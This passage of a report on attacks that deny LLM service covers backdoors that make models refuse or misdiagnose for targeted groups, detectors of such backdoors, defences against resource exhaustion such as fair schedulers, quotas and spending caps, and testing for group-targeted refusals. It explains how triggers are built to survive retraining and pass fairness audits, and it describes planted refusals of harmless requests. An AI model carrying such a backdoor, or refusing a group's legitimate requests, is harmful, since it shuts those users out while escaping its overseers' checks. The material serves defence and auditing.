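On photographs of skin lesions, the trigger made the model answer "melanoma" for women and mostly did not change its answers for men. Just after the poisoning, the model correctly classified 11% of the triggered images of women and 60% of those of men. Luo and Shu then trained it on two further sets of clean images, as a hospital might. Accuracy on triggered images recovered to 62% for women and 93% for men, leaving a gap of 31 points. Two earlier attacks of this kind began with larger gaps of 64 and 56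 points, which fell to 9 and 6.

The difference came from how the researchers prepared the trigger. During the poisoning, they repeatedly trained the model on clean stand-in data and adjusted the trigger until it survived this training. They also pushed the model's internal representations of triggered images of women into a tight cluster, away from the normal ones, so that later training tended to move the cluster as a whole. The attacker must be able to guess what the model's buyers will train it on.

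Without the trigger, the model was right about 96% of the time for women and 95% for men, so it would have passed a fairness audit. The better of two standard defences, removing unneeded neurons, cut the gap in one test from about 15 points to 6. Luo and Shu also report that replaying old examples during later training, a common way to stop models forgetting, made the discrimination worse. That finding is hard to interpret because the other training methods have gaps of 58 to 69 points in that comparison, while the gaps in the main results for the same model and images are 28 to 33.

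These models gave wrong answers instead of refusing, so the attack is closer to sabotage than to denial of service. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into the victims' images, perhaps through the software that takes them. But the method doesn't depend on the answer being a diagnosis, and a refusal should be at least as easy to plant. Testing a model with ordinary questions and finding no group-targeted refusals therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor.

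### Detectors since SAI

Several detectors published in 2026 look for traces that many backdoors share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) splits the internal activity of poisoned models into thousands of features and finds five that recur across attacks. One attack made the model refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger, and suppressing a single feature stopped these refusals completely. Another made the model give dangerous medical advice to users from a particular country, and suppressing the same feature reduced this behavior by 81%.

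They also tested a denial-of-service attack in which the model refused everyone who lacked a password. Suppressing features had no effect, because the trigger in this attack is the password, which restores normal service. Strengthening some features did unlock the model. A defender who only switches off suspicious features would therefore leave users without the password locked out.

Other defences check adapters directly. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers and report 100% accuracy on three families of small models. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, look for spikes in activity at about 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the model, and reject the prompts that cause them. Their method works only if the trigger stands out from ordinary input, and the word "lawyer" may not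 stand out enough to be detected.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) starts from a signal closer to SAI. A particular direction of activity inside a model corresponds to refusing, and five kinds of backdoored adapter shifted this direction further from the original model's than a clean adapter did. The SAI researchers found that their poisoned Llama 2 7B showed strong activity along such a direction for questions about the Democratic Party and little for other topics. The comparison in *LoRA-Patch* can be made without knowing the trigger, but all five backdoors were the older, triggered kind. SAI reuses the model's existing way of refusing, so it may shift the direction much less.

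## Defences against exhaustion

Exhaustion is easier to defend against than a planted refusal, because an operator can count the requests, tokens and dollars each user consumes. Most defences cap one of these somewhere along a request's path. OWASP recommends many of these defences in its entry on unbounded consumption, but gives no measurements of how well they work.

### At the network edge and the login

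Companies that filter traffic drop junk packets on their own large networks before the packets can fill the operator's connection. This works against network-layer floods but does much less against properly formed questions, because the 120 questions per second that would overload the small chatbot described earlier look like ordinary traffic. Filters also make mistakes, as in OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026.

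Requiring users to log in ties each request to an account that the operator can limit, bill or close. This stops anonymous floods and forces attackers to spend time or money opening accounts, but legitimate users give up some privacy and convenience. The defence fails when an attacker steals a user's API key, and cancelling the key also cuts off its owner. Owners can reduce the damage beforehand by giving each key a low spending limit and access to only the models it needs. An operator under attack can also stop accepting new accounts, as DeepSeek did in January 2025, but this turns away every genuine new user.

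### Why quotas should count tokens

A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 30,000 output tokens a minute if each answer has 500 tokens, but 1.92 million if each has 32,000. An attacker who asks for long answers can therefore use 64 times as many output tokens as an ordinary user without breaking the limit. Under a quota of 30,000 output tokens a minute, asking for longer answers does not raise the attacker's maximum.

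Token quotas are hard to enforce because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. If the operator deducts tokens only afterwards, an attacker can start 60 long answers at once and commit the server to 1.92 million tokens before any are counted. The operator can instead reserve the maximum length when a request starts and return the unused tokens when it ends. This prevents the overshoot but slows down some honest customers. A program that allows 4,000 tokens per answer but usually needs 500 could run only seven requests at a time on a 30,000-token quota.

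Fixed quotas also waste capacity when the service is quiet. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, replayed ten minutes of real chatbot traffic from 27 clients on a server running Llama 2 7B. With a limit of five requests per minute for each client, the server processed about 340 tokens per second, compared with 779 under a scheduler that rejected no requests. Raising the limit to 30 increased throughput to 747, but the heaviest clients then delayed the other clients again.

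### Long inputs and limited memory

An input limit rejects a request above a certain size before the model reads it. It stops the huge inputs that exhaust a server's memory, but it also blocks people with long documents. It doesn't stop short prompts that produce long answers, such as ThinkTrap's.

Admission control determines whether an accepted request can start yet, usually by checking how much memory is free. The operator must choose how much memory to reserve for the answer, and Wang and colleagues showed on vLLM and SGLang that attackers can exploit a reserve that is too small or too large.

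Capping the memory each account can hold would make such attacks harder. Sheng and colleagues note that a similar cap would divide the service more evenly, but could leave part of the server idle when few people are using it.

### Serving the least-served user next

By default, serving programs such as vLLM take requests in order of arrival, so a user who sends a thousand requests makes everybody behind him wait. Sheng and colleagues replaced this order with the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which keeps a running total of the service each user has received. It works as follows:

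1. When a user's request starts, the scheduler adds the number of input tokens to that user's counter. It then adds 2 for every output token, because output costs more to produce. The operator can choose other weights.
2. When there is room for another request, the scheduler picks the waiting user with the lowest counter and starts that user's oldest request.
3. When a user with nothing in the queue sends a request, the scheduler raises that user's counter to the lowest counter among the users already waiting, unless it is higher already. Otherwise someone could stay away for a day and then monopolise the server while his counter caught up.

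Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and each request has 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens and takes 10 seconds to run. Each request adds 500 + 2 × 500 = 1,500 to a counter. A heavy user sends 100 requests at once, and a light user sends one request 15 seconds later.

| Time | What happens | Heavy user's counter | Light user's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Heavy user's first request starts | 0 | 0 |
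| 10 s | It finishes and his second starts | 1,500 | 0 |
| 15 s | Light user's request arrives and the scheduler raises her counter | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 20 s | Heavy user's second request finishes and the light user's starts | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 30 s | Light user's request finishes and the heavy user's third starts | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The light user waits five seconds for her request to start, instead of the 985 seconds she would have waited if the server had handled requests in order of arrival. The heavy user is delayed by only ten seconds, and he has the whole server whenever nobody else needs it. A real server runs many requests at once, but it can use the same rule to choose which request joins the batch next.

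Sheng and colleagues proved that if two users always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive over any period is at most

2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M)

where M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. In most of their tests M was 10,000, so the limit was 40,000 weighted tokens, whether the period lasted a minute or a week. No scheduler can promise a gap below half of that if it keeps the server busy and never interrupts an answer. They also proved that a user who asks for comfortably less than an equal share has all her requests served. In one test, a client sent 30 requests a minute while another raised its rate past half the server's capacity, and the first client's response time hardly changed.

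### What many accounts do to it

Equal sharing gives each of n active accounts 1/n of the server. A light user competing with one heavy user can have half. If the heavy user uses 99 accounts and keeps requests waiting on all of them, the light user's share falls to 1%. She will still get prompt service if she needs less than that, but a company running a busy chatbot needs more and will face delays.

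The guaranteed waiting time weakens in the same way. For a user with nothing waiting or running, the next request starts within

2 × (n − 1) × U / a

seconds, where U is the larger of the two products in the previous formula and a is the server's lowest speed in weighted tokens per second. With U = 20,000 and a = 1,500, the limit is four minutes for 10 accounts and more than seven hours for 1,000. Actual waits are usually far shorter, but under attack the limit stops being much of a promise.

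VTC can also give users different weights, so an operator could give new accounts a tenth of the weight of established ones. The 99 fake accounts would then count as 9.9, and the light user's share would rise from 1% to about 9%. However, genuine new users would get the same reduced weight as the fake accounts.

VTC also never interrupts an answer once it has started. If an attacker has already filled the memory with long answers, as in the first stage of Fill and Squeeze, the light user may have to wait for one of those answers to finish, even when next in line.

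### Newer schedulers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, object that equal numbers of tokens can take very different amounts of time and processor use. Their scheduler keeps one counter for the user, based on tokens and waiting time, and another for the machine, based on throughput and processor use. It serves the user with the lowest weighted sum of the two. It needs an estimate of each request's demands before the request runs, so small models predict them from the prompt. They report up to 1.3 times VTC's throughput and a time to first token up to 60% shorter. An attacker would presumably look for prompts whose answers run much longer than predicted.

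VTC shares out service fairly over time, but it can still delay a particular request badly. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, built a scheduler called FairInference that sets a deadline for every token:

deadline = time the token would take if each user had a fixed share of the machine + δ

Here δ is the extra delay the operator will allow. The scheduler estimates the first term from hardware measurements and runs the requests closest to their deadlines first. It also protects part of each moderate user's KV cache from eviction. The protected part is the user's equal share minus what the server can restore within the allowed delay. If the share is 10 gigabytes and the server can restore 4 in time, the scheduler protects the other 6.

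The table gives waiting times for a moderate user sharing a server with one heavy user, calculated from the multiples that Bali and colleagues report. DLPM is another fair scheduler.

| Scheduler | First token | Between tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, no fairness rule | 211 s | 85 ms | 217 s |
| DLPM | 102 s | 80 ms | 106 s |
| VTC | 90 s | 146 ms | 95 s |
| FairInference | 3.2 s | 47 ms | 5.3 s |

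FairInference's developers ran the comparison and chose the workload, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The guarantee holds only while new questions arrive slowly enough for the server to read them in its spare time. For eight users on the tested hardware, it guarantees each only about the speed of a batch of 50 requests with 4,600 tokens each, even if a user's own requests would run faster alone. Each user's equal share shrinks as the number of users grows, so fake accounts weaken this guarantee too.

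### Caps on answers and reasoning

An output cap limits the cost of each request. At $20 per million output tokens, a 50,000-token answer costs a dollar, but a cap of 4,000 tokens limits the output cost to 8 cents. A cap also frees memory sooner, which is probably why Fill and Squeeze failed against the model that Wang and colleagues limited to 8,192 tokens.

A low output cap affects reasoning models most, because they may reach it before writing any answer, as in the Chatter experiments. Separate limits for reasoning and the answer help if the model can be made to stop reasoning and answer from what it has worked out so far.

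A timeout limits a request's running time instead of its token count. It works well against a stuck request, but when the whole service is slow, ordinary requests time out too. Their users try again, so the server repeats work it had nearly finished.

Other methods are meant to stop only wasteful output. According to Zhang and colleagues, most aim to save money on ordinary questions. Some train the model to keep to a budget, some stop it once its confidence in an answer is high enough, and some allow more reasoning for harder questions. With the last kind, someone who writes a question that merely looks hard would get the extra reasoning.

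One survey names few defences designed with an attacker in mind. RecurrentDetector looks for repeating patterns in a model's internal activity and halts the loop. PD³F changes the order in which requests run and makes the end-of-text marker more likely. Both defences seem better suited to runaway text than to long reasoning that stays on topic. The detectors tested against ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap did little to stop either attack.

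A detector's false positives can matter more than the attacks it catches. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also stops 1% of harmless requests. It stops 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so about 92% of the requests it stops are harmless. These would mostly come from people who need long or repetitive output, such as translators and programmers. Moving a suspicious request to a slower queue does these users less harm than blocking it.

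### Tool calls and spending ceilings

A cap on the length of each answer doesn't protect an agent, because an attacker can make it take many short steps, so the operator also needs a limit on the whole task. Using the earlier figures for an agent's growing history, 50 steps cost $5.50, while a 20-step limit would stop the task at about $1.00. The limit would also stop a legitimate user's 50-step task at step 20, and the user would lose the work already paid for. An agent that saves its work and asks permission to continue avoids most of that loss, provided someone is there to answer.

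A step limit on one agent may not count work that it passes to other agents. OWASP suggests limiting the total number of actions as well as the number queued. For a group of agents, this means one shared budget that shrinks whenever any of them calls a model or a tool.

A spending ceiling stops a denial-of-wallet attack whatever method the attacker uses, but it also shuts the service down. If a shop sets a ceiling of $3,000 a month and an attacker runs up $180 an hour, the chatbot stops after about 17 hours and stays off for the rest of the month. With a ceiling of $100 a day, it stops after 33 minutes and returns the next morning, though the attack may resume. Separate ceilings for each customer are better, because one account can then exhaust only its own budget. They don't help much if the chatbot accepts anonymous visitors, so the shop may need to reserve part of the budget for customers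 who have logged in.

### Turning requests away and using a smaller model

When requests arrive faster than a service can answer them, it can refuse some immediately, which is called load shedding. Suppose the overloaded server in the earlier queue example, which received 120 requests a second and could finish 100, keeps at most 100 waiting and refuses the rest. It turns away one request in six, and the others wait about a second. However, the attacker, who sends 40 of the 120 requests, still takes a third of the capacity. Load shedding works best when the service can tell which requests to refuse first.

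A gentler defence is to answer with a smaller model. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this for image recognition, in which a small model on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the picture to a larger model in the cloud. Slight changes to the pictures made the small model unsure, which raised the share passed on from 46.3% to 99.9% and more than doubled the cloud's load without any extra requests. In a simulated queue near its capacity, the slowest 1% of ordinary users' requests took about ten times as long.

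Their defence limits how many requests each source may pass to the cloud, keeps some capacity for users who have logged in, and serves those users first. A request over the limit gets the small model's answer, which the device has already computed. For n identities, each with a starting allowance B and a refill of R requests per second, the total admitted in W seconds can reach

n × (B + R × W)

which an attacker can raise simply by adding identities. A cap on all anonymous users together removes n from the formula. With the starting allowance of 20 and the refill of 14.95 per second that Gu and colleagues used, anonymous users get at most 917 cloud answers a minute, however many identities the attacker has.

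This protection leaves some genuine anonymous users with worse answers, and they may not know it. If an attacker sends nine-tenths of the anonymous requests and the cap admits requests at random, the attacker also gets nine-tenths of those 917 places. The tests used image classifiers, but the same trade-off applies to a language service that first tries a model needing less compute.

### When fallback spreads the damage

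Many organisations reach language models through a gateway, a program that distributes requests among several copies of a model. If one copy returns errors, the gateway stops using it for a few seconds (a cooldown) and sends requests to the other copies or to a fallback. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cooldown Landmines* that one customer of a gateway can use this mechanism against another.

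In a test of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, two customers could each send 15 requests a minute, but the two main copies of the model accepted only six a minute each, or 12 in total. When one customer sent 14 requests, within its quota, both copies began returning rate-limit errors. The gateway then put the copies on cooldown for all customers, so the second customer's requests went to a European copy instead of the main ones, which were labelled as American. If that customer's data has to stay in one region, the fallback breaks that rule, and switching the fallback off leaves the customer with no service.

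The cooldown can also outlast the overload. In one run with a 15-second cooldown, the model answered direct requests 3, 6 and 9 seconds after the attacker stopped, while the gateway was still refusing the second customer. In another test, without customer quotas, bursts every 25 seconds blocked 148 of 219 test requests over a minute and a half, though the attacker was active only about 1.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues also triggered cooldowns with requests that the gateway had rejected for exceeding the attacker's own quota. Two of these requests, neither of which reached a model, were enough to push the second customer to the fallback.

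They fixed the last problem by making the gateway ignore its own rejections when it judges whether a copy is working. For the others, they gave each customer a separate cooldown record for "too many requests" errors and kept a shared record for real faults. Over five paired runs, the original design sent the second customer's requests to the fallback in 54 of 60 cases, and the new design did so in none. The gateway now sends more pointless requests to copies that have reached their limit, because each customer has to discover the limit separately.

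### People whom the limits exclude

A token limit gives speakers of some languages less use of a service than others, because the same sentence takes more tokens in their language. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, learn their word fragments largely from English text, so they break other languages into smaller pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,000 Wikipedia sentences in 200 languages. GPT-4's tokenizer at the time needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

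Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps without closing them. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in professional translations of the same news articles, using tokenizers from widely used current models. The table applies his ratios to a quota of 30,000 output tokens a minute, assuming an English answer takes 500 tokens.

| Language | Tokens compared with English | Answers per minute |
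|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 60 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 to 1.40 | 43 to 63 |
| French | 1.31 to 1.58 | 38 to 46 |
| Hindi | 1.34 to 4.56 | 13 to 45 |
| Khmer | 2.43 to 14.32 | 4 to 25 |

The choice of model matters a great deal. The Hindi figure is 1.34 with the tokenizer for Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 with the one for Alibaba's Qwen3. Serval's company is developing its own tokenizer, so he has an interest in showing that French takes many tokens, but anyone can repeat most of the counts. His prototype used 11.5% fewer tokens for French than a tokenizer by the French company Mistral, but 30% to 38% more for Spanish and German.

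Input and output caps counted in tokens, like token quotas, allow less text in some languages than in English. According to Serval, a 128,000-token context window holds only as much French as would take 81,000 to 98,000 tokens in English. Fair schedulers that count tokens make the disadvantage worse, because the same conversation uses more tokens in Khmer than in English, so the scheduler serves the Khmer speaker later.

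An operator could give larger quotas to speakers of languages that need more tokens for the same text. However, the operator would have to pay for the extra computation, and an attacker could write in Khmer to claim the larger quota. Petrov and colleagues favour building tokenizers that treat languages more equally. This addresses the cause, but an existing model would need further training to use a new tokenizer.

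Blocking network addresses also excludes legitimate users, because universities, mobile phone companies and privacy services often put thousands of people behind one address. If 5,000 students share an address and each sends one question every ten minutes, the service receives 500 requests a minute from a single source, which looks like an attack. An attacker who can send traffic through the same network can deliberately get all of them blocked.

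Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, which quotas and fair schedulers depend on. The checks also exclude people without a bank card, an accepted phone number or official papers, and people who would be in danger if the operator knew who they were. An operator can reduce this exclusion by giving anonymous users a small quota and asking for proof of identity only when someone wants more.

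## Detecting and limiting the exclusion of groups

An operator who counts tokens and dollars will notice a flood, but the overall refusal rate, like the uptime figure, hides the exclusion of a small group. Suppose a service normally refuses 2% of requests, and an attack raises the rate to 10% for a group that sends 1% of the traffic. The overall rate becomes

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.08%

At 100,000 requests a day, the service now refuses about 2,080 instead of 2,000. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 44 either way, and changes in what people ask move it further, so nobody would investigate an extra 80. Within the group, refusals rise from 20 a day to 100, while chance typically moves that count by only four or five.

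The operator can see that rise only if it knows which group to look at and who belongs to it. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) told Microsoft's security reviewers to ask how they would notice wrong outputs that cause no error reports, and what it would take to make a model deny access to legitimate users. Both questions apply to a service that politely refuses one group, since it denies those users access without causing error reports.

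### Matched testing

In a matched test, the tester sends two or more versions of a request that differ only in the group they name or imply, then compares the answers. A question about headaches might come from a lawyer in one version and a plumber in another. Since nothing else differs, a gap between the answers that is too large to be chance comes from the mention of the group.

Testers can imply a group through a first name, a town, a language or a dialect. This is closer to how real users write, but it makes the requests harder to match. Rewriting a question in another dialect changes most of its words, so a gap may come from one particular word rather than the implied group. It helps to add a control pair, which is two versions of a request that differ in a detail that should not matter. Such details can matter more than a tester would expect, as shown by the earlier finding that a user's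 football team changed GPT-3.5's refusals.

The number of requests needed for each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true refusal rates. The constant 7.85 reflects two conventional standards. If the rates are really equal, the test reports a difference only 5% of the time (5% significance). If they differ as much as p₁ and p₂ do, it detects the difference 80% of the time (80% power).

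| Refusal rate, comparison group | Refusal rate, tested group | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 2% | 5% | about 590 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |

At the 1.2 cents per exchange calculated earlier, the smallest test costs about $3 and the largest about $90. Writing 3,800 different questions is the harder part, because repeating a question adds little information. The formula is rough when refusals are rare. With 135 requests, the comparison group should get only about three refusals, and correcting for such small counts raises the requirement to about 160 requests.

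The tester can do better by comparing the two answers to each question. Suppose the model refuses 2% of the questions regardless of who asks, and a planted behaviour makes it refuse another 8% for one group only. Only the questions that the model refuses for one group and answers for the other matter. If there are six of these and the same group is refused each time, the chance of a result this lopsided without bias is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With about 100 questions, the tester has an 80% chance of finding at least six.

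Mistakes in sorting the answers further increase the number of requests a test needs. In a large matched test of refusals by group, Khorramrouz and Levy sorted answers into full refusals, partial refusals (which do the task but add warnings or reservations) and compliance. A list of stock phrases caught most of the full refusals, and each model then sorted the rest of its own answers. When two people checked 500 of the labels, the F1 score was about 92%. If a grader mislabels 4% of refusals and 4% of other answers, true refusal rates of 2% and 10% look like 5.8% and 13.2%, and the tester needs about 245 requests per group instead of 135. An operator who suspects that a model is poisoned should also use something other than that model to grade its answers.

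Testing many groups produces false alarms. Among 41 groups that a model treats identically, a test at 5% significance will flag about two. Dividing the 5% by 41 keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. It also raises the number of requests needed to tell a 2% rate from a 10% rate to about 285 per group.

A model can also serve a group badly without refusing its requests. To compare quality, graders can judge pairs of answers without knowing which group each answer went to. To compare delay, the tester should alternate requests between the groups so that both meet the same load. If response times have a standard deviation of one second, detecting a quarter-second difference takes about 250 requests per group. None of these comparisons will find a backdoor like Luo and Shu's unless the test requests contain its trigger.

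### Groups nobody thought to test

A matched test covers only the groups on the tester's list. Khorramrouz and Levy's 41 groups did not include gamers or lawyers, two of the targets in the SAI experiments. Marshall and colleagues describe a group that hardly anyone would list, people who are denied service because their names match a banned word. The AI system learns to ban such words from the way trolls use them.

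Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combinations of groups, using 400 of their requests for each. Combining a seldom-refused nationality or religion with a transgender identity often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for the nationality or religion alone. With GPT-4o, some combinations drew more refusals than transgender people did as a single group. Combining two often-refused groups, however, usually gave a rate between those of the two groups. A tester therefore can't work out the rate for a combination from the rates for the separate groups.

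The four lists (5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities) make 5,250 combinations. Testing each with 135 requests would take about 710,000 requests and cost about $8,500. A large company could afford that, but about 260 combinations would look suspicious by chance alone.

A cheaper plan is to screen many groups lightly and retest the suspicious ones. The SAI models refused about nine in ten of the target group's questions, and asking five questions for each of 1,000 groups would almost certainly reveal a rate that high. At a 2% background refusal rate, about 96 groups that aren't targeted would also get at least one refusal. Retesting those with 135 requests each brings the total to about 18,000 requests, or about $215. However, this plan would miss a group with a 10% refusal rate 59% of the time.

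Cluster search finds excluded groups from the service's own logs, without a list of groups to test. The operator converts each request, including any profile text sent with it, into a list of numbers, as a RAG system does with documents. A program groups similar requests into clusters and counts the refusals in each. Some clusters, such as questions about making weapons, should contain many refusals, so the program compares each count with the number that an older, trusted model would refuse. People then read the clusters where the two numbers differ most, work out what the users have in common and run a matched test to check that guess.

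Clusters have to be large enough for a group's higher refusal rate to stand out from chance variation. Suppose the normal refusal rate is 2% and there are 10,000 clusters of 50 requests. About 30 clusters will contain five or more refusals by chance. A group with a 10% refusal rate would average five, so it would be hard to distinguish from those clusters. With 200 requests per cluster, that group would average 20 refusals instead of the normal four, a count that would almost never occur by chance, even among 10,000 clusters. These are calculated figures, and real logs are messier. Jagielski and colleagues showed that clustering finds vulnerable groups, but they were looking for groups to attack.

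The logs also underrepresent people who gave up. Someone who stopped after the first refusal appears in only one request, and someone who never tried because friends said the service was useless doesn't appear at all.

### Measuring without collecting sensitive data

Matched testing uses invented users and needs no information about real ones, so it is the obvious starting point for an operator who doesn't record religion or ethnicity and shouldn't have to. But it measures how the service treats invented people who write in the tester's style. Volunteers from the group can partly make up for this by sending their own questions and reporting only the number of refusals.

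Operators who infer group membership from names, addresses or writing style can greatly underestimate a gap in refusal rates. Suppose a program recognises 90% of a group's members but also picks out 5% of everyone else. If the group makes up 1% of users, only about 15% of the people picked out belong to it. With true refusal rates of 10% for the group and 2% for everyone else, the operator would measure about 3.2% for the people picked out and 2.0% for the rest. The measured gap is 1.2 percentage points instead of eight, and detecting it takes about 2,700 requests from each set of users instead of 135.

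The errors also tend to affect particular people. A program that identifies a group by surname will miss members who changed theirs when they married, and those members may have a different experience of the service. The program also produces a list of people who seem to belong to the group, which would be very useful to someone who wanted to exclude them.

Collecting the data openly, with consent and strict limits, gives more accurate results. This has become somewhat easier in the EU. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July extend the legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, for certain data processing to detect bias.

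### Checking data, adapters and code

Marshall and colleagues advise developers to assume that someone has already compromised their training data. Developers should record where the data came from and who can change them, so that they can trace a bad example back to when it entered, and should check the data daily for unusual shifts. Marshall and colleagues do not report how much poisoning these measures catch.

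Counting refusal examples each day is a useful way to detect planted refusals. If a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples contains about 300 genuine safety refusals, an attacker who plants 100 more increases the size of the set by only 1% but the number of refusals by about a third.

Reading the refusals is better still. If 100 of 400 refusals are planted, a reviewer who reads 20 refusals at random has about a 0.3% chance of missing all the planted ones, compared with about 82% for 20 random examples from the whole set. In the SAI test on healthcare policy, 20 planted examples were enough for the attack, and a reviewer who read 50 of the 320 refusals would miss all of them about 3% of the time. Reading all 320 takes less than three hours at half a minute each. A planted refusal is easy to recognise when the question is plainly harmless, but a refusal to discuss one party's healthcare policy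 could pass for ordinary caution. Reviewers should therefore read refusals on the same subject together, so that a one-sided pattern is easier to see.

Buyers usually cannot inspect an adapter's training data because it is not included. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, confirms that the adapter is the one somebody tested, but not that it is safe. PEFTGuard, a program that inspects weights, did not flag any of the ten SAI adapters it examined. However, the operator has the original model and can run the same matched questions with and without the adapter. This comparison would have exposed the SAI adapters if the questions had covered the targeted group.

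An insider can exclude a group without altering the data. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, which compares discriminatory model poisoning to a denial-of-service attack, also describes someone adding a rule to the scoring program so that a certain group never gets a favourable result. It recommends keeping that program under version control, which records each change and who made it. Testing the model alone would miss such a rule, so testers should send their matched questions through the complete service. O'Reilly's recommendations are meant for discussion and include no test results.

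### Testing updates and rolling back

Each new version of a model, adapter, filter or system prompt can introduce a gap, so the operator has to repeat the matched test before and after every change. An operator that updates weekly and tests at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect two or three false alarms a year for each group tested, and can resolve most of them by retesting with new questions.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual increase in refusals. If an attacker raises a group's refusal rate by one percentage point per update, a test with 135 requests would miss each increase, since even the first step, from 2% to 3%, takes about 3,800 requests to detect. After eight updates the rate is 10%, and a comparison with a fixed older version would find the gap with 135 requests.

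Operators often don't control the model underneath their service, because a provider updates it. They can ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, and otherwise have to repeat the test for excluded groups on a schedule.

Once a test shows a gap, the quickest repair is to return to the last version without it. Marshall and colleagues' questions for a security review include whether the developer can roll back a model and whether it can quarantine bad data and retrain. Rollback restores service within hours if the operator has kept the old files, but it undoes every improvement made since then and works only if the old version is clean. Training the refusals away is slow and, as the SAI tests showed, incomplete.

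### Appeals and second models

An appeal lets a human reviewer overrule the AI system, but its value depends on the affected person knowing that something went wrong. A patient refused by a medical chatbot knows this, but a rejected candidate in the CV experiment would not. The people who appeal may not be those who suffer most, because confidence, time and language all affect who complains.

Appeals also take staff. If a service refuses 20,000 requests a day and a tenth of those users appeal, reviewers who spend three minutes on each case need 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time people. That is reasonable for loans and jobs but difficult for a free chatbot. Even so, a sudden rise in appeals from people with something in common is a useful warning that a group is being excluded, and an operator can count appeals without deciding each one.

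A second model can review refusals with much less computation than it takes to check every word. If the main model refuses 2% of requests, reviewing them adds about 2% more requests, whereas CleanGen, which checks every word against a clean model, doubles the computation. O'Reilly proposes something similar for older kinds of model, comparing each prediction with that of a simple, trusted model. If the two differ too much, the system uses the trusted model's prediction or sends the case to a person. O'Reilly also warns that the trusted model has to stay secure and unchanged.

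Letting the second model answer automatically would weaken the safety system. If 18,000 of the 20,000 refusals are correct and the second model wrongly answers 5% of those 18,000 requests, the service would give out 900 more harmful answers a day. It's safer to use the second model as an alarm and let it answer only on subjects where a wrong answer does little damage.

The second model may also share the fault. Khorramrouz and Levy tested three models from different companies and found that they shared much of their refusal pattern. Comparison with another company's model is better at detecting a planted refusal, which would normally affect only one of the two models, than a bias that both learned from similar data.

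### Telling an attack from an accident

The investigator first has to find which part of the service causes the gap. They can rerun the matched questions without the retrieved documents, then without the safety filter, the system prompt or the adapter, and see which removal closes the gap. A gap that closes when the documents are removed suggests planted text, while a gap that remains in the bare model comes from its training.

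The investigator next needs to find when the exclusion began. With 64 saved versions, they can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat, finding the first faulty version in six tests. They can then see which data, adapter or code was added in that version, and use records of where the data came from to narrow the search to particular contributors. Timing alone is weak evidence of motive, since accidental faults also arrive with updates.

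The bad training examples themselves often help show whether the exclusion was deliberate. Honest labelling errors usually come from many people and fall unevenly across subjects, as with the annotators who labelled tweets in African American English as offensive. Deliberately poisoned examples are more likely to come from one source within a short time and to have similar wording. Pairs of harmless questions, refused for one group and answered for another, as in the SAI training set, are fairly strong evidence of intent, because there is no reason to include them in ordinary safety training.

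Comparison with earlier versions can also show that an outsider did not cause the gap. If the original model had the gap before anyone fine-tuned it, the cause lies with its developer, as with DeepSeek-R1's refusals about Falun Gong. The gap may then be a policy or a side effect. Some cases will stay unresolved, because a careless contractor can produce a thousand mislabelled examples from one account in one week, much as an attacker would. The operator can repair the service before establishing whether the exclusion was deliberate, since the people shut out lose the same service either way.

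### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. These requirements cover attacks that make a system refuse to serve a particular group.

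Article 15 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, and life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision covers public authorities. A CV screener that an employer buys in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 15.

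Under the EU AI Act, an ordinary chatbot is generally not a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models have had other duties since August 2025, including publishing a summary of their training content, but this summary is far too coarse to reveal a few hundred planted documents.

### Discrimination law and Colorado's new statute

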